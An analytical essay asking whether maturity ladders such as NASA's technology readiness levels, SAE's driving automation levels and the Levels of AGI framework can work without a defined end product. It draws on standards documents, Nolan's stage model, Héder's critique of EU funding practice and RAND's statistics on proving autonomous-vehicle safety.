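# Can a Maturity Ladder Work Without a Defined End Product?

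## What is a maturity ladder, and what does its top rung do?

A maturity ladder is a numbered series of levels that describe how far a technology or an organisation has developed. Each level, or rung, has a short description, and a system or a firm belongs on the rung whose description fits it. Ladders are common in engineering and management. NASA grades the readiness of its technologies from 1 to 9, and the car industry sorts driving systems from 0 to 5. *What Makes a Useful Maturity Model?* (Pöppelbuß and Röglinger, 2011) reports that researchers and practitioners have proposed hundreds of ladders, on subjects as different as digital government and knowledge management.

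In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind proposed a ladder for artificial intelligence whose rungs include artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Definitions of both differ, but AGI is roughly an AI system as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is roughly one far more capable than humans across virtually all of them. The engineering ladders seem to end in something definite, such as a flown mission or a car that can drive anywhere. The AI ladder has no such endpoint, so one may wonder whether its numbered levels mean anything.

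### Three ladders and their rungs

The oldest of the three is the scale of technology readiness levels, or TRLs, which NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived in 1974 with seven levels. NASA formally defined the levels in 1989 and adopted a nine-level scale in the 1990s, according to its *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a table of definitions, every level has an exit criterion, a document showing that the work of that level is done. At TRL 1 the document is a peer-reviewed publication of the underlying research, and at TRL 9 it is the recorded results of a mission. The fuel cells that made electricity aboard the space shuttle were at TRL 9. Other organisations have tailored the wording to their own products. *Technology Readiness Levels* from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines the top rung more generally, as a technology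 that is part of a product and has operated successfully in its intended environment.

The driving ladder comes from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries. Its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides the task of driving between a person and a system. The higher the level, the more of the task the system does. Levels 1 to 4 also have an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as road, speed and weather, in which the designers intend the system to work. Level 5 has no such limits.

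*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 position paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, presents a ladder for AI in the form of a grid. The rows are six levels of performance, most of them set by comparison with skilled adults, and the two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shape of proteins, is at Level 5 in the narrow column because it does its one task better than the world's top scientists. Level 5 in the general column is superintelligence. General systems at Levels 1 through 4 all count as some grade of AGI, and the authors think that Level 2, "Competent AGI", which is three levels below the top, comes closest to most earlier definitions of AGI.

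| Number | Technology readiness level | SAE level | Performance level in *Levels of AGI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | No automation: the driver does everything | No AI |
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Driver assistance: the system controls either steering or speed | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | Partial: the system controls both, and the driver supervises | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
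| 3 | Proof of concept by analysis and experiment | Conditional: the system drives, and a person takes over on request | Expert: at least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Components work in the laboratory | High: the system drives and copes with its own failures, within its ODD | Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Components work in simulated operating conditions | Full: as Level 4, but without an ODD | Superhuman: better than all humans |
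| 6 | High-fidelity prototype works in a relevant environment | | |
| 7 | Prototype works in the actual operating environment | | |
| 8 | Final system qualifies through test and demonstration | | |
| 9 | Final system works in an actual mission | | |

The columns share only their numbering. A TRL of 4, for example, is unrelated to an SAE Level 4.

Morris and colleagues cite the SAE levels as their precedent because a shared set of levels had made it possible to discuss policy and progress on automated vehicles clearly. They wanted the same for AI, and they deliberately left out a single end point. One of their six principles is to focus on the path to AGI, "not a Single Endpoint". They reasoned that a series of levels leaves room for several rival definitions of AGI, each at its own rung, and helps policymakers consider risks that arise along the way as well as the extreme ones people associate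 with the end.

### The case against a ladder with no end

The word "maturity" already carries the idea of an end. Mettler (2011), in *Maturity assessment models*, starts from a dictionary definition, "the state of being complete, perfect or ready", and infers that maturity implies progress from an initial stage to a desired or normally occurring end stage. An apple matures into something that the grower could have described beforehand. If a ladder measures progress of that sort, then a ladder for AGI looks like a category mistake, and the complaint against it runs as follows:

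1. Each rung of an engineering ladder gets its meaning from a specified target, such as a mission to fly or a car that drives everywhere.
2. AGI and superintelligence have no such target.
3. So nobody can grade a system on the rungs of a ladder for AGI or superintelligence.

The first two lines are premises and the third is the conclusion. The conclusion follows only with the unstated assumption that a rung can't get its meaning any other way. The first premise covers only engineering ladders, so it could be true even if other kinds of ladder got their meaning from something else.

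Some of Mettler's remarks about young technologies still make the assumption tempting. Early in an innovation's life, the field has not settled on a dominant design, and the levels of any maturity ladder for it are extremely uncertain. There may be no cases from which to derive them. Quite possibly no person or firm has met the requirements of the final level, so the ladder's account of development is untested there, where it matters most.

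A well-documented case of this in management research is the model of how organisations take up computing that Richard Nolan published in 1973. *Evolution and organizational information systems* (King and Kraemer, 1984) traces the model through its successive versions. Nolan plotted the computing budgets of three firms, found that they followed an S-shaped curve, and used its turning points to identify four stages: Initiation, Contagion, Control and Integration. By his account, no organisation had yet reached the fourth. A year later Gibson and Nolan renamed the fourth stage Maturity and wrote that some organisations were already there. Computing costs then kept growing, though the model implied they would level off. By 1979 the model had six stages, and Maturity was the sixth. A firm on the top rung in 1974 could therefore have been two rungs below it five years later without changing anything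 it did. Nolan now described Maturity as the point where a firm's portfolio of applications is "complete" but, as King and Kraemer observe, did not specify how to recognise completion.

The problems with Nolan's model are limited evidence for the argument, because the model suffered from a failed forecast as well as a vague top rung, and only the vague top rung is relevant. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger also report that academics and practitioners adopted the model widely and regarded it as useful, even though attempts to confirm it empirically gave conflicting results. People evidently got some use out of a ladder whose top rung kept changing, though its popularity is poor evidence that the grades were meaningful.

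### What "a defined end" can mean

Much of the argument's force depends on the phrase "specified target", which can stand for at least three different things.

It can mean a final state, a condition with nothing above it. Nolan's Maturity was supposed to be one, at least most of the time. (The 1974 version left open that new technology might upset the balance and set off a fresh curve, and in that case Maturity was only a resting place.)

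It can also mean a mission specification, which states the task, the operating conditions and the performance that a system must achieve. A system can pass a test against this specification even if better systems are possible. For example, NASA explains that if an engineer suggests a major improvement to the shuttle's fuel cells, the new idea starts over at TRL 1 while the original design stays at TRL 9. The original cells have met the mission's requirements, which did not define a final state for the technology.

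The least demanding sense is a direction in which more of something is better, or less of it. For example, some jet engines have chevrons, saw-toothed edges at the back that reduce noise by smoothing the mixing of hot and cool air. Two engineers can agree on which of two nozzles is quieter without knowing how quiet an engine could ever become. They need a way to compare noise and an agreement that less of it is better.

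Writers on stage models have tended to treat the final state and the direction of change as one thing. King and Kraemer distinguish "evolutionist" models, which have both a direction and a destination, from "evolutionary" models, which take no position on either and describe only how one state gives way to another that works better locally. They consider Nolan's model mostly evolutionist and see this as a weakness. As Pöppelbuß and Röglinger summarise their advice, maturity models should focus on the factors that drive change rather than on a sequence of levels toward a predefined end state. A ladder with a direction but no destination fits neither description, and is roughly what Morris and colleagues asked for when they put the path before the end point.

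### What people use a ladder for

"Cannot be graded" is as slippery as "specified target", because a grade can serve more than one purpose.

The simplest use of a maturity ladder is to rank systems by maturity. A funder may want to know whether a fuel cell or an engine nozzle is further along, although they are very different technologies. The National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* describes technology readiness levels (TRLs) as supporting consistent comparisons of maturity between different types of technology.

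A ladder can also show whether a system has passed a threshold. NASA's aeronautics projects generally move from fundamental research to systems research at TRL 3 or 4, though NASA has no firm rule. This use requires no comparison with other technologies, only a judgment of whether this one has reached the rung. For such assessments, Pöppelbuß and Röglinger ask that each level have its own criteria, precise enough to distinguish it from other levels and verifiable by different assessors.

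Finally, people use a ladder to judge how much work remains. A manager who hears that a component has reached TRL 6 will probably think it is two-thirds of the way up, and may budget accordingly. That inference is shaky even for TRLs. Chevrons went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, a climb that the NASA manager who recalled it called almost meteoric, so other technologies presumably take much longer to climb the same rungs.

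Morris and colleagues want their levels to help people compare models, assess risks and measure progress. Comparing models depends on the order of the levels. Assessing risks depends mostly on thresholds, since they attach particular risks to particular levels. For instance, they expect job displacement to become a serious concern around "Expert AGI". Measuring progress could mean showing only that this year's systems rank higher than last year's, which again depends on order. Or it could mean estimating what fraction of the distance to AGI or superintelligence the field has covered, which involves a claim about how much remains. The argument against AI ladders could hold for one of these uses but not for another.

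### Numbers that sort and numbers that rank

How much we can infer from a rung's number depends on the kind of scale it belongs to. The standard vocabulary for scales comes from the psychologist Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defines measurement, in the broadest sense, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and different rules produce different scales.

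On a nominal scale, numbers only sort things into kinds. The usual example is the numbers on football players' shirts. Player 10 is not twice player 5, or better than player 5, and if the team swapped shirts before the season, the numbers would identify the players equally well. An ordinal scale also puts things in order. If a tannery sorts its leather into numbered grades, a buyer can tell that one hide is better than another, but not by how much. The step between the top two grades may be much larger or smaller than the step between the bottom two.

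You can't tell from a ladder's numbering which kind of scale it is. SAE International classes its own levels as nominal, even though they run from 0 to 5. The performance levels in *Levels of AGI* appear ordinal, since each rung from Level 2 to Level 4 requires a higher percentile than the one below, and a percentile is only a position in a ranking. TRLs also look ordinal, because a technology at 7 is further along than one at 4.

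According to Stevens, a claim based on an ordinal scale should remain true when the numbers are replaced with others that preserve their order. If NASA squared its levels, they would run 1, 4, 9, 16 and on up to 81. Every technology would keep its place in the order, and every threshold would sit between the same two rungs. But a component at TRL 6, which had seemed two-thirds of the way to the top, would now be at 36 out of 81, or 44 per cent. The component hasn't changed, so neither fraction measures its progress. The top rung is clearly defined as a successful mission, but the ladder still doesn't show how far away it is. To work out how much remains, an engineer would also need to know the size of the steps.

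## How much of a technology readiness level depends on the mission?

A technology can move up a good part of the TRL scale before anyone has chosen a mission for it, and the standards are fairly explicit about how far. This complicates the argument against AI ladders, which starts from the premise that each rung of an engineering ladder gets its meaning from a specified target. TRLs look like the best example of such a ladder, since their top rung is a successful mission.

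### Where the mission comes in

For TRLs 4 to 7, the main document in NASA's exit criteria is a record of tests whose results agree with the engineers' predictions. The levels differ in what the engineers test and where they test it. At TRL 4 it can be a rough assembly on a laboratory bench, while at TRL 7 it has to be a high-fidelity unit in actual operating conditions. Only the criterion for TRL 9 mentions a mission, but the mission already affects earlier levels through the test conditions.

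Two documents define those conditions. ISO's *Space systems* (2013) is the international standard for readiness levels, written mainly for space hardware. ECSS's *Technology readiness level (TRL) guidelines* (2017) is a handbook for applying it, from a body in which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations agree on common standards. In both, the operational environment is everything the hardware will have to endure, including radiation, dust, vibration and electrical interference. The relevant environment is the smallest part of the operational environment needed to demonstrate the hardware's critical functions. A laboratory environment need not resemble either, so engineers can run a laboratory test without knowing where the hardware will go. They need at least a rough idea of the destination to identify the relevant environment.

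| TRL | What NASA wants on file | What ECSS expects people to know about the mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peer-reviewed publication of the research | Potential applications, without performance requirements |
| 2 | Description of the concept, its feasibility and its benefit | A possible application, with broad requirements |
| 3 | Results that confirm predictions of key parameters | Preliminary requirements, which can cover several missions |
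| 4 | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment | As at TRL 3 |
| 5 | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of scaling requirements | Preliminary requirements and the relevant environment |
| 6 | Test results that agree with predictions | Mission objectives, operational environment and performance requirements, on which the stakeholders agree |
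| 7 | Test results that agree with predictions | As at TRL 6 |
| 8 | Test results that verify predictions | As at TRL 6 |
| 9 | Results of mission operations | As at TRL 6, with the duration of operations |

Roughly speaking, TRLs 1 to 4 need no named mission, TRLs 6 to 9 do, and TRL 5 is somewhere in between. According to ISO, a technology at TRL 1 has no specific mission, and at low levels the requirements can be preliminary and aim at several missions. At higher levels engineers need definite performance requirements, so they have to know the mission and the system that the hardware will be part of. ECSS puts the change at TRL 5, where assessors begin to grade a technology against a specific mission environment. NASA practice is similar. *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) matches low levels to a generic class of mission,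 medium levels to a "design reference mission" (a representative mission used for planning), and TRLs 6 to 9 to the requirements of a specific mission.

Beauchamp and Frerking trace terrain-relative navigation from TRL 1 to TRL 9. The technology lets a lander work out its position by comparing camera images with a map. It was at TRL 1 in 1989, when researchers explored the idea in a study for a Mars sample-return mission. In 2004, at TRL 2, the concept had widened to landings on many bodies in the solar system. Tests with images of Mars and data from a sounding rocket took it to TRL 4 by 2007. In 2015 the team reached TRL 6 by flying a prototype on a helicopter and completing a preliminary design for a named mission, Mars 2020. The rover's landing in 2021 took the technology to TRL 9. Researchers had a mission in mind from the start, but for years it did little to determine the grade.

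The boundary at TRL 5 also has exceptions. ECSS describes ground demonstrators that bring a technology to TRL 6 or 7 through qualification not tied to a specific mission, such as lifetime tests of batteries. Electronic components typically reach full maturity at TRL 7 or 8, before any flight, because manufacturers design them with enough margin for a wide variety of missions. A software building block, such as an operating system, can reach TRL 6 when its developers have validated it for the full range of intended uses. In all these cases somebody still specifies the conditions and the performance, but the specification covers many missions. ISO likewise recommends the levels for monitoring technology that serves either one mission or "a family of future missions".

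The mission at the top of the ladder also does not determine where the levels below it go. The ladder NASA published in 1995 and the later ISO standard both end with a system that has flown successfully, but their middle levels differ. According to ECSS, the ISO standard inserted a new TRL 5 for tests on small-scale models, moved the old TRLs 5 and 6 up by one, and dropped the old TRL 7, a prototype demonstration in space. Hardware at TRL 5 on the 1995 ladder is therefore at TRL 6 on the ISO one.

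All this fits NASA's purpose in introducing the levels. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017), a history of the scale, describes the 1989 paper in which three NASA officials set out the original seven. Until then, NASA had developed technology to meet the needs of large programmes such as Apollo. The officials wanted to add "technology push", the development of some technologies before any programme needed them. NASA couldn't prove such a technology on a mission, so it needed another way to express how mature the technology was. Even the level required for flight varied by component. Electronics could fly at Level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, while propulsion systems needed at least Level 6 and preferably Level 7.

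### Why a proven technology can lose its level

At the upper levels, a grade applies to a technology in a particular use. ECSS warns that the assessment is "not intrinsic to a technology", and that a technology at TRL 9 in one application can fall as far as TRL 4 in another.

Imagine a battery that has powered a satellite in Earth orbit for years and is at TRL 9. Suppose that its critical function, holding charge, depends mostly on temperature. ECSS's guidance on re-use then works out as follows:

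- An engineer puts the same battery on a second satellite, in conditions no harsher than before. It stays at TRL 9.
- The new launch will shake the battery harder than the assessment allowed for, but temperatures will be the same. The operational environment has changed and the relevant environment hasn't, so the battery drops to TRL 5 or 6.
- The battery has to survive nights on the surface of Mars, colder than anything in its record. Both environments have changed, and it can be at TRL 4 at most.

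NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, has a simpler rule for such "heritage" systems. If the architecture and the environment have changed, the system drops from TRL 9 to TRL 5, at least initially. It may move up to TRL 6 or 7 if analysis shows that the old and new conditions are close enough.

The battery is the same in all of these cases, but the evidence for it has become less relevant. An engineer can learn little about Martian nights from the battery's years in Earth orbit, whereas a laboratory demonstration that the cells work remains just as valid. That probably explains why ECSS's limit in the worst case is TRL 4, the last level that a technology can reach on generic requirements.

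It also means that comparisons between technologies need to specify the context of use. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, from the Swiss government's research office, SBFI, includes this condition in its definition, which says the levels allow consistent comparison "in the context of a specific system, application and operational environment". A funder who hears that one battery is at TRL 9 and another at TRL 6 can't conclude that the first is the better choice for Mars.

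A technology's readiness level can fall even when its use stays the same. ISO counts a technology as mature only if people can reproduce it, so hardware that met its requirements by chance doesn't qualify. A mature technology may drop to a lower level if its electronics become obsolete or an organisation with unique skills closes, so an assessment is valid only for a given time.

Major upgrades, such as an improvement to the shuttle's fuel cells, start over for much the same reason as re-used hardware. The National Research Council's *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* (2008) adapts the level descriptions that John Mankins of NASA wrote in 1995. In these, TRL 9 covers small fixes soon after launch but not planned improvements. A new engine for an existing reusable launch vehicle "would start over at the appropriate level" rather than take on the vehicle's TRL 9. The vehicle's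 flights so far used the old engine, so they don't show that the new one works. The new engine may still start above TRL 1, since an engine built on familiar principles may already have laboratory results.

The new engine also lowers the vehicle's grade. Under NASA's rule, a system is only as mature as its least mature part, so a single element at TRL 2 puts the whole system at TRL 2. High grades for all the parts don't guarantee a mature system, because engineers may never have tested the parts together. Héder gives the example of the Mars Climate Orbiter, whose technologies were individually at high TRLs. NASA lost it because some components used metric units and others imperial ones.

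### Taking the ladder out of space

The levels had spread well beyond space by the time the European Union adopted them for general research funding. One early use was in weapons programmes. Héder recounts that in 1999 GAO graded the technologies in a number of US defence programmes and found them anywhere from TRL 2 to TRL 9. The immature ones caused most of the extra cost and delay. GAO advised the Department of Defense not to acquire anything below TRL 7, and the department compiled its own assessment guide. The department no longer tied the levels to a space mission, but a weapons programme has its own requirements that can replace it.

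The EU's case was different because its research programme covered fields with no common mission. Héder studied the change through white papers, policy papers and descriptions of research programmes, first from NASA and the defence world and then from the EU. In 2011 an expert group from large industries recommended that the EU apply TRLs throughout its research and development. From 2014 the EU's Horizon 2020 programme used them to set the limits of projects, though unevenly. Work on paper-based electronics, for instance, was to start at TRL 3 and aim for TRL 5, while the chapter on health didn't use the levels.

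The EU's wording stayed close to NASA's, with TRL 9 defined as an "actual system proven in operational environment". Héder's main finding is that the levels lost their concreteness when the EU adopted them. Space, weapons and to some extent software had guides that explained what evidence each level required. The EU wrote none for its other fields and made little use of those that existed. Héder argues that without agreed criteria, no one can establish a level indisputably. Since a level holds only for a particular application, a technology with several applications has several TRLs. An applicant could presumably quote whichever suited the call, and Héder expected people to abuse the scale to obtain funding.

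Héder adds that some environments, such as computing, change from year to year, while space stays essentially the same. SHA-1, a method of producing a digital fingerprint of a message, was safe in practice when it came out in 1995. By 2015 anyone with about $100,000 to spend on cloud computing could defeat it, and Héder points out that no level exists for a technology that was once at TRL 9 and is now useless. He concludes that calling a computing technology TRL 8, for example, is meaningful only if the environment and date are given. This is a fair description of the problem. ISO's rule that old assessments can lapse already deals with part of it, but the EU had kept the numbers without the procedure for revising them.

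Funding plans also suffered. At Boeing, most projects had reached TRL 6 before the company had committed 10 per cent of their total funds, so the last three levels accounted for nearly all the cost. One EU scheme nevertheless budgeted one to two million euros to take each technology from TRL 6 to TRL 9, about what other projects received for cheaper levels. The expert group also seemed to expect that hardly any technologies would fail. Yet if 10 per cent failed at each of the eight steps from TRL 1 to TRL 9, only 43 per cent would reach TRL 9 (0.9 to the eighth power).

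Héder concluded that the policy was likely to do harm, but he acknowledged that his evidence was indirect. When he wrote, hardly any of the projects required to use TRLs had finished, so he could show that the EU had specified its levels poorly but not that its research had suffered.

### A scale for any technology

In *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, Townes (2026) tried to adapt the scale for people who have no single mission in mind. The adapted scale is meant mainly for university technology transfer offices, which license researchers' inventions to companies. An office may handle a drug, a medical device and a new material in the same week, so it can't rely on a scale for spacecraft.

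Townes rewrote the definitions in general terms, added examples for drugs, medical devices and everything else, and introduced a TRL 0 for the bare idea. The steps are still of unknown size, so TRL 8 doesn't mean twice as much as TRL 4, although Townes suggests that the zero gives the scale this quality of a ratio scale. At TRL 7 a pre-production prototype has given promising results in "an intended environment", and at TRL 9 the technology is ready for use there or for the market. In place of a mission, the definitions refer only to this intended environment, which the user has to specify. The top level is also easier to reach, because the technology has to be ready for use but need not have been used successfully.

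A small pilot tested the scale in two ways. First, two directors of technology transfer offices, each with more than 15 years' experience, rated how clear and useful the definitions were. Their ratings gave an index of usefulness of 0.8 out of 1, which Townes considers acceptable for two experts. Townes then invited 22 other people to grade ten technologies from summaries of one or two pages, and to grade them again at least two weeks later. Five took part, and four graded all ten technologies both times.

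The raters hardly agreed with each other. One technology received a 9, a 6, a 3, a 6 and a 4 in the first round. Townes measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. It was zero or slightly negative in the first round and 0.21 in the second, and neither result was statistically significant. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, rose from −0.05 to 0.21, but even tentative conclusions require at least 0.667. Individual raters were more consistent with their own scores from one round to the next, with a correlation of about 0.56 and an alpha of 0.53.

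Townes nonetheless interprets the results as support for the idea that a generalised scale can reduce variation between users, but calls for a larger study to establish this. The agreement figures don't support that interpretation, though they also don't show that removing the mission caused the disagreement. Nobody graded the same technologies with NASA's original definitions, the raters had only a brief introduction to the scale, and short summaries may have left out information they needed. Townes proposes better instruction and a coarser scale of five levels. There is also some reason to think that tailoring the scale helps. When ten raters applied a version adapted to research on health and social services to six cases, their intraclass correlation was 0.90. That version wasn't designed around a space mission, but its checklist was written for one kind of work.

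There is still a reasonable case for a general scale. Without one, every purpose would need its own, and Townes already lists sixty proposed kinds of readiness level, including ones for football, tropical storms and love. Hardly any have had a serious test of validity. Researchers studying whether maturity affects the chance that a company will license an invention also need a measure that works across inventions. Despite his criticism, Héder thinks that a common vocabulary could help people from Europe's varied engineering and corporate cultures work together, and that a proper assessment at each level would mean more testing and documentation than most fields are used to. He makes this conditional on guides for each discipline. All fields would then use the same numbers and outline, and each would supply its own environments and evidence.

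### Whether one mission is enough

Even with a definite mission, the standard for success can be low. Under ECSS's guidelines, hardware reaches TRL 9 once it is in service on its mission and the whole system has passed a commissioning review early in operations. Assessors can consider how long it has been running only as additional information. The National Research Council's version of Mankins's TRL 9 description puts the end of the last bug-fixing at about 30 days after launch. ECSS is stricter with electronic components, which typically need two years of normal performance in flight.

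In 2015, Jeremy Straub's *In search of technology readiness level (TRL) 10* proposed a tenth level because he considered one successful mission too weak an end point. A single flight may succeed through luck or mild conditions. The top of the scale has been raised before, since NASA's original seven levels ended with a system validated in space.

Australia's renewable energy agency was concerned that a technology at TRL 9 might still fail to find buyers or investors, so it created a separate Commercial Readiness Index. The index has six levels, overlaps with the upper TRLs and ends when investors regard the technology as a "bankable" class of asset. A solar technology at TRL 9 can therefore still be near the bottom of the index.

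Adding a TRL 10 would change what counts as finished, but it wouldn't have to change the tests for lower levels. A battery would still reach TRL 6 by performing its critical function in the relevant environment, so engineers would still need to know how cold the nights are at its destination.

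## Does SAE Level 5 specify an end product?

SAE Level 5 only partly specifies an end product. A mission specification has to state a task, the operating conditions and the required performance. In the 2021 edition of J3016, SAE International defined the task in detail, described the conditions by reference to human drivers, and did not state the required performance. Level 5 still looks more definite than TRL 9 because anyone can picture a car that drives everywhere.

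### A target borrowed from human drivers

The driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, controlling speed, and noticing and responding to hazards. It doesn't include deciding where to go or when to leave. The system must also bring the car to a safe stop if something fails.

A Level 5 system must handle all road conditions in which a "typically skilled human driver" could reasonably drive an ordinary car. Its designers can't exclude night, rain or awkward neighbourhoods, only conditions that a person couldn't manage either. SAE International gives white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice as examples. A Level 5 car that meets a flood may pull over and wait, as a sensible driver would.

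This is more realistic than "drives everywhere", but it leaves open who counts as typically skilled. J3016 contains no sample of drivers, no measure of their skill and no definition of how much risk is reasonable. A driver from northern Norway may readily cross a snowy mountain pass that a driver from Lisbon would refuse to attempt. Two engineers could therefore agree on everything a car can do and still disagree on whether it is at Level 5. AI ladders that measure systems against people have the same problem.

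The car also only has to drive within "its region of the world". A car that can drive on every road in the United States but stays out of Canada and Mexico can still be Level 5, as long as the reason is legal or commercial. SAE International allows this because the literal requirement "might otherwise be impossible to achieve". But it rejects the label "fully automated" for slow shuttles confined to a city centre.

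The exception makes the level depend on why a limit exists. SAE International acknowledges in a footnote that limits at the lower levels can also be commercial, so a passenger whose car turns back at the city boundary can't tell whether the software would fail on the other side or the company just sees no profit there. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of how people use the levels, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) report that even specialists discuss where Level 4 ends and Level 5 begins.

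J3016 sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of completed trips. One Level 5 car could crash ten times as often as another, and both would still be Level 5. SAE International says the document is a classification and "imposes no requirements". By contrast, ECSS expects stakeholders to have agreed on performance requirements for hardware at TRL 6.

### Why the manufacturer assigns the level

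SAE International considers it impractical to specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively verify a system's level. Instead, the manufacturer assigns the level according to how it intends the system to work. A prototype designed for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. A system designed for Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it encounters a road it can't handle.

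In principle, a car could be at SAE Level 5 before its first trip, whereas NASA requires documented results from mission operations before it grants technology readiness level (TRL) 9.

The rule makes sense because the levels define what people must do while the system is on, and people need to know that before they set off. They couldn't know it if the level changed with everyone's performance. At Level 3, for example, the person in the driver's seat has to take over when the system requests it. If that person falls asleep, the car is still at Level 3 and that person is still responsible for taking over.

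Outsiders can still catch some wrong level assignments. If a supposed Level 4 system occasionally relies on a remote person to take over the driving, it is really at Level 3, and an investigator could discover this from how the service operates. No similar observation would show that a system can drive wherever a person can.

The focus on people's jobs also explains why SAE International calls its levels nominal, meaning that they sort systems into kinds without ranking them. Driverless airport shuttles have been at Level 4 for decades because they run on enclosed courses, but a Level 3 system that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is technically harder to build. SAE also prohibits fractional levels such as 2.5.

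Kim and colleagues found that the public, manufacturers and policymakers widely treat the levels as a ranking, although the numbers are only labels, and that some manufacturers advertise "L2+" systems. They suggest replacing the numbers with descriptions such as "assisted driving", or at least making it much clearer that they are labels.

### The German ladder that stopped at Level 4

SAE International took most of its ladder from an earlier German one that had no equivalent of Level 5. The German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had assembled a group of engineers and lawyers to work out how German law applied to automated vehicles. *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, defined five degrees of automation, which correspond to SAE Levels 0 to 4.

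| BASt degree | Example | What the driver has to do | SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | Ordinary car | Steer and control speed | 0 |
| Assisted | Adaptive cruise control | Do one of the two and monitor the system constantly | 1 |
| Partial automation | Motorway assistant | Monitor constantly and be ready to take over at any time | 2 |
| High automation | Motorway chauffeur | Take over after a warning, within a certain time | 3 |
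| Full automation | Motorway pilot | Nothing while the system is on; if the driver ignores a request to take over, the car brakes to a standstill | 4 |

"Full automation" here meant full control "within the specification of the application". For the motorway pilot, that was motorway driving up to a certain speed. The group did not yet foresee fully automated vehicles fit for public traffic, and mentioned a forecast that complete automation might not arrive before 2050.

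The ladder served its legal purpose without including a car that drives everywhere. German traffic law required drivers to pay constant attention and to be able to take control at any time. According to BASt's summary, partial automation met these requirements, but a driver who stopped paying attention to traffic came into conflict with the law, so the legal boundary ran between partial and high automation. The group could also check each degree of automation against other rules. For example, the international steering regulation then in force required automatic steering to switch off above 12 km/h, which ruled out the motorway assistant at motorway speeds even though its driver would be watching the road.

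None of these findings depended on what lay above the motorway pilot. The assistant, the chauffeur and the pilot all drive on the same motorways, up to some top speed, but they differ in what they leave to the driver, and that difference gives the degrees their meaning. This counts against the first premise of the argument against AI ladders, that each rung of an engineering ladder gets its meaning from a specified target.

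When SAE International published its first edition in January 2014, it largely adopted the German degrees, changed their names and added Level 5 at the top. The German "full automation" became "high automation", although the motorway pilot had not changed. The international association of vehicle manufacturers then added a sixth level too. German official usage eventually followed. *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*, from the Federal Government, includes a Level 5 at which the system has full control "in all traffic situations and at every speed". That version doesn't exclude situations a human driver couldn't handle, so taken literally it is even harder to satisfy than SAE's.

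Each step from Level 0 to Level 4 hands another part of the driving to the system, but the step to the new Level 5 only removes the limits on where and when the system can do the same job. SAE International acknowledges that the division of labour and the driving conditions are two separate dimensions, which it merged into one set of levels for simplicity. A full description of a Level 4 system therefore has to include both its level and its operational design domain (ODD), a combination SAE International calls a usage specification.

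Level 5 does offer more than Level 4 to people who can't drive. A blind person can use a Level 4 taxi within its service area but not outside it. SAE International points out that only a Level 5 car could meet all the mobility needs that an ordinary car meets for someone who can drive.

### Why "all conditions" resists testing

Suppose that testers draw 10,000 road situations at random and a car handles every one of them. They can't conclude that it never fails, but they can put an upper bound on how often it fails. Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three, and it takes four steps:

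1. Let p be the chance of failure in each situation. If the situations are independent of each other, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So p is about 3/n.

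For 10,000 situations, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or one failure in about 3,300 situations. At that rate, a car that met 100 such situations a day would fail roughly once a month. To lower the bound tenfold, the testers would need ten times as many situations and still no failures.

The bound also applies only to the mix of situations from which the testers drew their sample. To test for Level 5, they would have to sample from every situation a typically skilled driver could manage in that region, and nobody has a list of those situations. Even with a complete list, the sample would usually miss rare conditions. If one situation in a million involves, say, a police officer directing traffic by torchlight in fog, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. A car that always fails in that situation would therefore pass the test about 99 per cent of the time, unless it failed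 at something else.

A car can have a low average failure rate and still be unable to handle a whole class of roads or weather. Level 5 means the car can handle every such class, so a single exception would make the claim false. A test drive can't cover them all, so it can't confirm Level 5. Under SAE's rule, a failure on one particular road doesn't automatically change the level either.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the American research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to road deaths. It started from the human record in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the human one. With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, this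 would take about twelve and a half years.

That is the best case. Estimating a fatality rate close to the human one to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injury rates are easier to test because injuries are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives a requirement of about 4 million injury-free miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

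One reply is that 100 cars is a very small fleet. A correspondent in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system safety mailing list, calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months. So distance is no longer much of an obstacle to the easier test, at least for a company that already has a large fleet on the road.

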